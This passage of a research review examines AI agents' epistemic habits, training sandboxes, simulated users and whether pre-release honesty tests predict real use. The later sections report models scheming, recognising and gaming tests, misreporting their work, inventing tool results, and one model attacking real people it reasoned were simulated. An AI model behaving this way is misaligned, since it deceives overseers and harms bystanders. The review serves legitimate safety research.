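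The models also did better when a question named the rule. Utah asks voters to write four identification digits on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When asked about this rule, the models explained the exception in 10 of 12 answers. When asked broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits in nine of 36 answers and the exception in only four of those nine. Those nine answers are a fairer comparison than all 36, because an answer that never mentions the digits can't mislead voters about what happens without them. The samples are too small to prove much, but the difference is in the same direction as in *BlindToChange*.

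The error rates probably overstate the problem for voters in general, since the researchers chose several states because their rules had recently changed. They also asked each question only once. They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack election safeguards that companies build into their consumer apps. But the sixth, Meta's Muse Spark, which they tested by hand in its ordinary chatbot, had the lowest share of accurate and complete English answers, 61%. That is only one model, but it suggests that consumer apps aren't necessarily better.

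States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reported more encouraging results for consumer products. In the fall of 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers to common voter questions and 6.9% of Google AI's contained a factual error. In early 2026, none did. Google's improvement is partly misleading, because during the second round it began replacing many of its written answers with lists of links, which don't state deadlines or other facts that could be wrong. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its improvement is more convincing, although the second round covered three states instead of six.

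ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. The worst lists were for Arizona, where candidates were still joining the race.

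## Does training in a more realistic sandbox improve transfer?

If agents overlook changed facts because nothing ever changed in their sandbox, a more realistic sandbox might help. A sandbox can be realistic in two ways: it has fidelity when it looks and responds like the real environment, and coverage when it contains the difficulties the agent will meet there. A saved copy of a million real web pages has high fidelity, but poor coverage if nearly every answer in it is true and easy to find. The invented webs that Shah and Ozgur used to test agents cover deception much better, although every law and company in them is fictional.

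The case for coverage comes from robotics, where engineers call the method domain randomization. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using simulated images that looked nothing like photographs. They gave every surface random colors or patterns, varied the lights and the camera, and scattered up to ten irrelevant objects across the table, hoping that with enough variety the real world would look to the network like one more variation. On real photographs, the network's error averaged about 1.5 centimeters, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

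Leaving the irrelevant objects out of training raised the error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters. On tidy tables the error rose only from 1.3 to 1.5, so a test without clutter would have missed the problem. The training clutter didn't need to match the real clutter. After training with geometric shapes around a can of Spam, the robot still picked up the can in nine of ten attempts when other groceries surrounded it. Clutter is more like irrelevant search results than like pages written to deceive, but the same logic suggests that a sandbox's false pages don't have to copy real scams.

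A realistic simulator still helps. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually bring the simulator close to reality before randomizing it, so that the random variation includes the real conditions. Tobin and colleagues fixed the height of the simulated table and put the camera roughly where the real one stood.

Training on the live web has the highest possible fidelity, but the designer doesn't control which situations it covers. In the earlier cross-checking example, believing the top result earned more than checking it unless over 8% of training questions came with unreliable results. If only 1% of questions on the live web did, believing would earn an average reward of 0.976, against 0.959 for cross-checking. If a designer raised the share to 20%, cross-checking would earn more, at 0.932 against 0.904.

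A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), calls for sandboxes that are both more realistic and more diverse. It says current ones simplify problems, offer too few scenarios and often ignore delays, changing interfaces and the behavior of real users. *LiteResearcher* (2026), however, argues for a virtual web with the structure of the real one but no connection to it, because the live web's noise and instability disrupt training. Leaving out server crashes is reasonable because they teach an agent little, but contradictory pages are also noise, and a skeptical agent has to learn to deal with them.

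Designers can add false pages to a sandbox while keeping the answer key correct, as Yang and colleagues did with Wikipedia. Rousseau and colleagues built a simulator that could do this too, but they used it only for testing.

### Offline and live training compared

*ProMMSearchAgent* provides the cleanest comparison. It trained two copies of an agent that answers questions about images, one on Wikipedia in an offline sandbox and the other on Google. Both copies had the same questions and reward, and each went through the training data once. Across five question sets, the copy trained on Google answered about 50.7% of questions correctly and the offline copy 48.8%, a gain of only 1.88 percentage points. However, the offline sandbox included some real web material, because its image-search tool returned results saved from Google.

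That comparison covers accuracy, cost and time. A separate experiment in the paper measures whether an agent looks things up when it doesn't know them, which is closer to an epistemic habit. Before training, the researchers had the model attempt each question eight times without tools. The reward favored using a search tool if every attempt failed, and answering directly if at least one succeeded. They trained the agent offline and then tested it with live text search.

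| Question set | Untrained model right without tools | Untrained model used a tool | Trained agent used a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | 30.4% | 80.5% | 74.7% |
| InfoSeek | 23.9% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| FVQA-test | 20.9% | 84.4% | 88.1% |
| LiveVQA | 8.3% | 71.4% | 94.0% |
| MMSearch | 7.2% | 86.2% | 96.7% |

How often the untrained model searched had little to do with its unaided accuracy. It searched least on LiveVQA, where it was almost always wrong without help. After training, the agent searched most on the two sets where the untrained model's unaided accuracy had been lowest. This suggests that an epistemic habit learned offline carried over to live search, but the evidence is modest because search rates for whole question sets don't show whether the agent searched on the right questions within each set, and there are no matching figures from the sandbox.

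The experiment also shows that accuracy reveals little about an agent's habits. The agent trained without the part of the reward that concerned searching used a tool on at least 99% of questions in every set, yet its accuracy was within 3.3 points of the selective agent's.

In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained agents on an invented encyclopedia of about 3,600 pages. They kept a link between two pages only if at least five of fifteen trial searches found the page it led to, so that the agent could in principle find the answer to every question. They call this high-fidelity simulation, but they emphasize the accuracy of the reward. In older sandboxes, the answer key sometimes contradicts the corpus, so the agent loses reward for a correct answer. SearchGym fixes that, but its agents never have a good reason to abstain and never encounter a deliberately false page.

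The researchers compared their 7B agent with two versions of an earlier agent, ASearcher, one trained offline and one on the live web. All three had live search during the test.

| Training | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Searches per question | Pages opened per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher, offline | 26.2% | 43.0% | 7.03 | 0.03 |
| ASearcher, live web | 38.8% | 32.0% | 5.92 | 0.07 |
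| SearchGym, offline | 42.7% | 49.0% | 3.71 | 0.90 |

Live training raised ASearcher's score on one test and lowered it on the other. SearchGym beat the live-trained ASearcher on both, though by only four questions out of 103 on GAIA. The sandbox may not explain all of this lead, because the SearchGym agent also trained on different questions and started with the easier ones. When Zhang and colleagues mixed easy and hard questions from the start, the agent's GAIA score fell to 34.0%, below that of the live-trained ASearcher.

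The study measured accuracy, the number of searches and pages opened, and the length of the agents' output. It didn't measure calibration or abstention, and its scoring would hide overconfidence. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, so three confident wrong answers didn't lower an agent's score if the other answer was right.

The least realistic sandbox has no search engine. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a search query, make up the results from memory and then answer. After training, they replaced the made-up results with real ones from Google or a stored collection. The table gives average accuracy on six question sets.

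| Model | With its own made-up results | With real results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 46.8% |

Three of the four models could use real search results without having trained on any. The smaller Llama did much better than a version trained with Search-R1's method, which scored at most 32.6% with Google. The larger Llama got worse with real results. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because they didn't resemble the results it had learned to write. If so, the way it had learned to search depended on the format of the results.

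They also counted searches and tested a rule that let a model search again after its first query only when its word choices showed growing uncertainty. The rule reduced searching by 20–42% and changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +1.5 points. But the researchers imposed it from outside, so we can't infer from this result whether the models had learned to search when unsure. Their calibration would be worth measuring, since a model that treats its own memory as search results throughout training might well trust that memory too much.

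Together, the three studies suggest that agents don't need live training to search the live web successfully. They provide much less evidence on whether those agents would be honest or careful there.

### What the snippets leave out

The most informative comparison for epistemic habits uses a sandbox that its designers made unhelpful on purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that imitates environments, including a search engine. The Qwen team used the model to create 1,000 fictional worlds, each with an invented database of 300–500 rows. One contains a ranking of the 2029 smartphone market, with invented phones from real brands. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, and it can't later confuse what it read there with facts about the real world.

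The team instructed the simulator to keep full answers out of its snippets, the short extracts shown with each search result, so an agent had to open the page to get the rest. They trained one copy of a 35-billion-parameter agent in these simulated worlds and another on a live search engine, then compared the two on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require collecting facts from the real web into a table.

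| Measure | Before training | Simulated search | Live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per task | about 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
| Pages opened per task | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Score for table entries (F1) | 34.0% | 50.3% | 45.6% |

Both agents learned to search less, presumably because their queries improved. But the agent trained on simulated search opened more pages, while the one trained on live search opened fewer. According to the Qwen team, real snippets often contain enough information, so the agent trained on them learned that it could skip the page.

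A less faithful sandbox can therefore teach an agent to read more carefully than live training, which can teach it to rely on search snippets instead of opening pages. Relying on snippets is often efficient, since a snippet is enough to confirm a simple fact such as a capital city. But snippets can leave out a date or correction that changes the answer, and an agent that rarely opens pages will usually miss it.

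Both page counts start at 2.5, which suggests that the team measured them on WideSearch rather than in the two training environments. If so, the agent kept its reading habit when it moved from a fictional web to the real one. However, the comparison covers only the first 60 training steps. Some of the difference may also come from the training questions, since the live agent must have trained on different ones because no real search engine could answer questions about fictional worlds.

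SearchGym's results support the same conclusion. Its agent also had to choose which pages to open during training, and it opened 0.90 pages per question on the live web. The two ASearcher agents hardly opened any. One of them had trained offline, so an agent can also learn to skip pages from training in a sandbox.

An agent can learn to open pages without learning to doubt them. The simulated snippets were incomplete, but the full pages agreed with the invented facts, so the agent learned to open a page to finish an answer and had no reason to question its contents. It might even have learned that the full page is always right, which would make a well-written scam page more dangerous. *Qwen-AgentWorld* says the agents learned to compare sources, but searches and page openings can't establish that. In Shah and Ozgur's test, GPT-5 sometimes read several articles and still repeated the claim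 from the false one. A better measure would be how often an agent looks for a second, independent source after reading a surprising claim, and whether it changes its answer when the sources disagree.

Other experiments by the Qwen team suggest that training in a more realistic simulator improves task success. When their specialized simulator imitated a platform for everyday computer work, training in it raised an agent's scores on two benchmarks by 4.3 and 7.1 points. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, one score rose by 1.3 points and the other didn't improve.

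In another experiment, a team trained agents to use software tools. The agents' average score on one benchmark, MCPMark, rose from 21.5% to 24.6% with plain simulation and to 33.8% when the team also instructed the simulator to produce errors and incomplete results. We can't credit the larger gain to coverage alone, because the team believes the instructions also made the simulator's responses more faithful.

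Search was the hardest environment to imitate. The best simulator scored only 37.8 out of 100 on measures such as factual accuracy and realism, yet an agent trained on simulated search did well on real pages.

### Does live training teach agents to check?

Zheng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with DeepResearcher, the 7B agent they trained on live search. They call real-world training "a fundamental requirement" for robust research skills and report that their agent learned to cross-check answers and admit when it had found nothing.

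The accuracy results don't establish that live training is required. DeepResearcher's largest lead over the best agent trained offline was 7.2 points, or nine of 125 questions, on Bamboogle. That agent, R1-Searcher, could search only Wikipedia during the test and had to use the first three results, while DeepResearcher could choose pages from anywhere on the web. The researchers say Bamboogle requires knowledge from outside Wikipedia, so R1-Searcher would have been at a disadvantage however it was trained. *ProMMSearchAgent* offers a fairer comparison, because its two copies differed only in the search tool they trained with. Live training added less than two points in that comparison.

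The evidence for better habits is four examples, one for each habit. In the first, the agent finds the right answer with its first search and then verifies it anyway. In the second, it recognizes that it hasn't found the answer and declines to give one. The other two show it planning and changing a search that isn't working. Zheng and colleagues did not count how often the agent did these things or check whether the model already did them before training.

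The reward gave the agent little reason to become more honest. It measured how many words the answer shared with the correct one, so admitting failure earned no more than a wrong answer, as in Search-R1's training. The researchers note that standard measures give no credit for admitting failure.

They did count tool calls, which increased during training, especially on questions that required combining several facts. That might reflect more cross-checking, but it could equally mean that the agent kept looking until it found an answer. The Qwen team's live-trained agent learned to search less and open fewer pages, so training with live search evidently doesn't make every agent search more.

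Live training also had gaps in coverage. The researchers removed time-sensitive questions, such as who currently runs Apple, because the search results might be unreliable. They also reused saved results when an agent repeated a search within a set period, such as seven days. Both choices make training more stable, but an agent could then train on the live web and still get almost no practice at noticing that a fact had changed.

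### Simulated users

Sandboxes also often replace people with language models. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how good a substitute the models are. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The customer-service agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

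The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. They tended to give details such as order numbers immediately, whereas people often had to be asked. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, people in 15.3%. When a conversation went badly, people sometimes accused the agent of being ridiculous, while the models more often tried another approach.

The models also expressed confidence differently from people. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B, a model built to imitate users, sounded unsure in only 3.0%. It sounded certain in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people. These counts are approximate because they rely largely on word lists.

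The study tested an agent rather than training one, but its results suggest what training with such users would leave out. If customers volunteer everything, an agent gets no practice at noticing that it lacks the information to act. If they rarely push back, it gets no practice at keeping a correct answer under pressure, something many of the models Basta and colleagues tested could not do. And if customers hedge about things they know, the agent may learn to ignore a real user's doubts.

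The reward can be unrealistic too. The benchmark marks a task as successful if the final database matches the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The score also can't distinguish an agent that completed a request from one that correctly refused it under company policy, so an agent trained on it would get no particular credit for explaining honestly why it couldn't help.

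*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Switching simulators changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

Greater fidelity is hard to achieve here. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, GPT-5-mini became more human in some respects, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They didn't test the alternative suggested by domain randomization, which is to train with a wide range of simulated customers, including vague, rude and mistaken ones, even if none of them is a convincing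 person.

### The missing experiment

No study seems to have varied the realism of a training sandbox and then measured calibration, abstention or source-checking in the open world, although the literature is new and one could easily have been missed. The Qwen comparison comes closest, but it measured page openings. Yang and colleagues varied the coverage of their sandbox and measured resistance to false claims, but tested on altered copies of Wikipedia. Xuan and colleagues measured calibration on live search, but all their agents had trained in the same sandbox.

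Researchers could test this directly by training four copies of an agent, two on real pages and two on invented ones. In each pair, one copy would train only on clean pages, and the other would also encounter false, outdated and missing information. They could then test all four and an untrained copy on the live web to see which trained copy kept the most of the advantage it gained in its sandbox.

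The answer may differ by habit. An agent needs a reason to check its sources, so checking probably depends mostly on which kinds of bad pages the sandbox covers. For calibration, the proportion of bad pages matters too, since an agent used to many of them might hedge too much on the real web. Developers could teach checking in a sandbox full of bad pages, then adjust the agent's confidence on a sample of ordinary live questions.

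The experiment would need little new technology. The Qwen team's simulator already follows written instructions about its search results, so researchers could have it generate outdated or contradictory pages while keeping a correct answer key. They would also have to record what the agent says about its confidence and its sources, which most of the training studies above did not do.

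## Do honesty tests before release predict behavior in real use?

Developers have to judge a model's honesty before release, using tests that can mislead them if the model recognizes a test and behaves differently. Suppose a model misreports its work on 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly identifies 99% of tests and 95% of real tasks, it will misreport its work on 0.1% of tests and 9.5% of real tasks. The behavior in this example is extreme, but the recognition rates are close to ones OpenAI has measured.

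### An early warning

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. The researchers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, and tested both models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

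The training cut o3's covert actions by about 97% in the constructed tests, but it cut deception by only 55%, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use. OpenAI warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable and says it doesn't fully understand the difference.

One possible reason is that the training also made the models more likely to recognize tests. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such thoughts, so some of the improvement probably depended on the model suspecting a test. However, Apollo Research reports that the models often guessed wrongly what a test was for and which behavior it was meant to encourage.

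Ordinary RL can produce the same suspicion. OpenAI later examined a capabilities-focused stretch of o3's training that came before any safety training. The model's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 2% of such tests at the start of that stretch and 20.6% at the end. The researchers also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade, reward or monitor the model. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, it might obey a rule only because a monitor could catch it breaking the rule.

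Later training had uneven effects on metagaming. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts by the time of o3's release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders, and OpenAI can't yet tell which. In another test, where the model could falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

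### Measuring test recognition

Researchers can search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, or they can show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the first method as a lower bound on how often models notice tests, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. The second is probably closer to an upper bound, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

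Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used both methods on GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as a test when a detector was asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

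The detector was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read each full transcript. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Honesty tests may be especially easy for models to recognize as tests. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that metagaming was particularly common in the impossible coding tasks, which are among its honesty tests.

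### Suspicious tasks and suspicious environments

A model may recognize a test because the task is unusual or because the environment looks fake. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute separated these causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They took records of their coworkers' ordinary work with the coding agent Claude Code and re-created the same tasks with an improved version of Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and the computer environment for another. Because the tasks matched, any remaining clue had to come from the environment.

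The best model picked out the re-creation 62% of the time, and most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. But models could recognize scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, and often pointed out that these were more sensitive than ordinary coding work.

An agent can falsely claim to have run a check during an ordinary coding task, so testers can look for everyday dishonesty without a scenario that might make the model suspect a test. Lies that a model would tell only when the stakes are high are harder to test for, because the scenario itself may raise suspicion. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion needn't distort a test if the same tasks also occur in real use, since the model would be equally suspicious there.

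Newer models may be harder to fool. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the tested model criticize each simulated message or tool result so that Petri could make it more realistic. They then showed the model a simulated transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 26% of the time, up from 10% without the revisions, and GPT-5.5 chose it 6% of the time, up from 1%. Even when the simulation re-created real coding tasks, no single technique got Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 to choose the simulated transcript as often as 20% of the time. The methods differ too much from those of Souly and colleagues for a comparison to show how much recognition has improved.

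Making the tests more realistic also changed which misbehavior they found. In the realistic tests, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed, partly because these tests were longer and gave it more to report. It also more often abandoned an assessment after one objection from a sympathetic user. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behavior overall, because the realistic tests no longer led it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. A short, artificial test can miss everyday dishonesty and make dramatic misbehavior look more common than it is.

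### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of invented scenarios. Their method, deployment simulation, starts with conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. They search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, then settle on a fixed definition of each kind. A grading model applies the definitions, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast for real use. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations the same way and compare the results.

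The study compared simulated and real conversations for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. On all three measures of test recognition, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a test and the open world, because the outcomes come from live users. But it measures a released model as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular piece of honesty training survived. Replaying the same conversations with two copies of a model, one with the training and one without, could show that. The data also excluded coding agents, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

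The simulation's main success was in predicting whether a rate would rise or fall between models. The researchers compared its forecasts with those from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of tests built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%).

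None of those 13 cases involves honesty, because Challenging Prompts covers only forbidden content such as hate and violence. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where it found no violations by any model and so couldn't predict a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9 of 14. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior in the study, including dishonesty, the simulation got the direction of large changes right 84% of the time.

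### How well did it forecast dishonesty?

Seven of the 20 kinds of misbehavior are forms of dishonesty. The table shows their rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents as true something its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims to have completed a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
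| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that a simulation would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and its actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

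The simulation's forecast for false reports about tools, which also became three times as common, was within 5% of the actual rate. But for five of the seven kinds of dishonesty, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would have given a better forecast. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for nine of the other 13 kinds of misbehavior.

Overall, Williams and colleagues found no advantage over assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). Their score measures how surprising the actual results would be if the forecast were correct. If graders flag $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate is $p$, the score is

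$$-\frac{K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)}{N}$$

and lower is better. Errors on common behaviors tend to count for more. The forecast for false statements was too low by a factor of only 2.5, but this did more damage to the score than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Dishonesty accounts for the whole shortfall, since the simulation scored slightly better than unchanged rates on the other 13 kinds combined.

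The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across three releases. This figure overstates how well the forecasts work, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with actual rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

The simulation is more useful when behavior changes substantially. Its estimate was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehavior that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which kinds will change that much.

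These forecasts also weren't made entirely before release, because the researchers improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out. They then finalized the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Their original forecasts, made before the release, also weren't clearly more accurate than assuming the rates would stay the same.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' conversations change or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of misbehavior when model $X$ continues conversations that users had with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ the actual rate after release. For GPT-5.4, the ratio of forecast to actual rate splits into two factors:

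$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor measures the effect of the change in conversations, because the same model continues both sets in the same simulated environment. The second measures the effect of the environment, because the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. The two errors can offset each other. If using old conversations makes a behavior look half as common as it is and the simulated environment makes it look twice as common, the forecast will be right by accident.

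The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the live product. They say they have since fixed these differences.

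That is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But when OpenAI later used the method for GPT-5.6, the environment still produced a median 1.5-fold error on GPT-5.5's conversations. The company couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. Its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but after the miss on GPT-5.4, that is only weak evidence that the behavior is gone.

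Rates of misbehavior also change after release. For the typical kind of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the product's instructions may explain some of this variation. Even an accurate forecast can therefore go out of date while the model stays the same.

Deployment simulation can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore recommends traditional tests for rare but severe risks and deployment simulation for problems likely to appear in ordinary use.

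### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step often depends on files and online services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services. Another model then tried to tell the real ending of a session from a simulated one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the simulator had all of them. In OpenAI's later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was 42%.

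There is some evidence that this simulation can predict misbehavior, which its ability to fool a judge doesn't guarantee. It indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that were seriously unwanted more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. In one real case, the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are weaker evidence about public use because OpenAI's employees may use agents differently from its customers.

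### Forecasts by outsiders

Independent researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for three recent GPT-5 models were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for such old data.

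For the six kinds of misbehavior that the researchers link most closely to agents, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds. All six are forms of dishonesty, such as misreporting finished work, lying about tools and concealing uncertainty. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, and hiding it from the grader roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. So the failures that matter most to a user who relies on what an agent reports are the hardest for outsiders to forecast.

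Traditional tests may still be useful for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat users. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). But both rankings may reflect general quality rather than honesty, and the WildChat replies were simulated, so the agreement doesn't show that Petri predicts honesty in real use.

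### Believing that the world is simulated

A model may believe that its surroundings are fake without believing that anyone is testing its honesty. A test will tend to overstate misbehavior if the model thinks its actions have no consequences, and to understate it if the model thinks someone is testing its alignment. Neither effect is certain. OpenAI notes that a model can recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the graders want it to follow every instruction.

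*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured the two beliefs separately. It investigated an incident in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model described these people as simulated. The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each model tried to attack someone outside the exercise.

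Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2%. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but it also stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so the 32% may overstate what it would do in a real exercise. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. They also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is better behavior rather than better recognition of tests.

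A model can also wrongly conclude that a situation is simulated. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the person it had targeted was real, it often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the person was invented, though many real programmers have such files. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026, which was the correct year. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, from any of the models, favored the conclusion that the person was simulated. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with its task.

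A pre-release test that only asked the model questions would have given it a good score and missed the danger. As the researchers added evidence that the person was real, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with the same evidence, it still attacked.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take misbehavior seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. They cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of taking the setting for a simulation in 0.76% of real internal traffic. If a model acted recklessly in half of those cases and never otherwise, it would do so about 3,800 times in a million real tasks.
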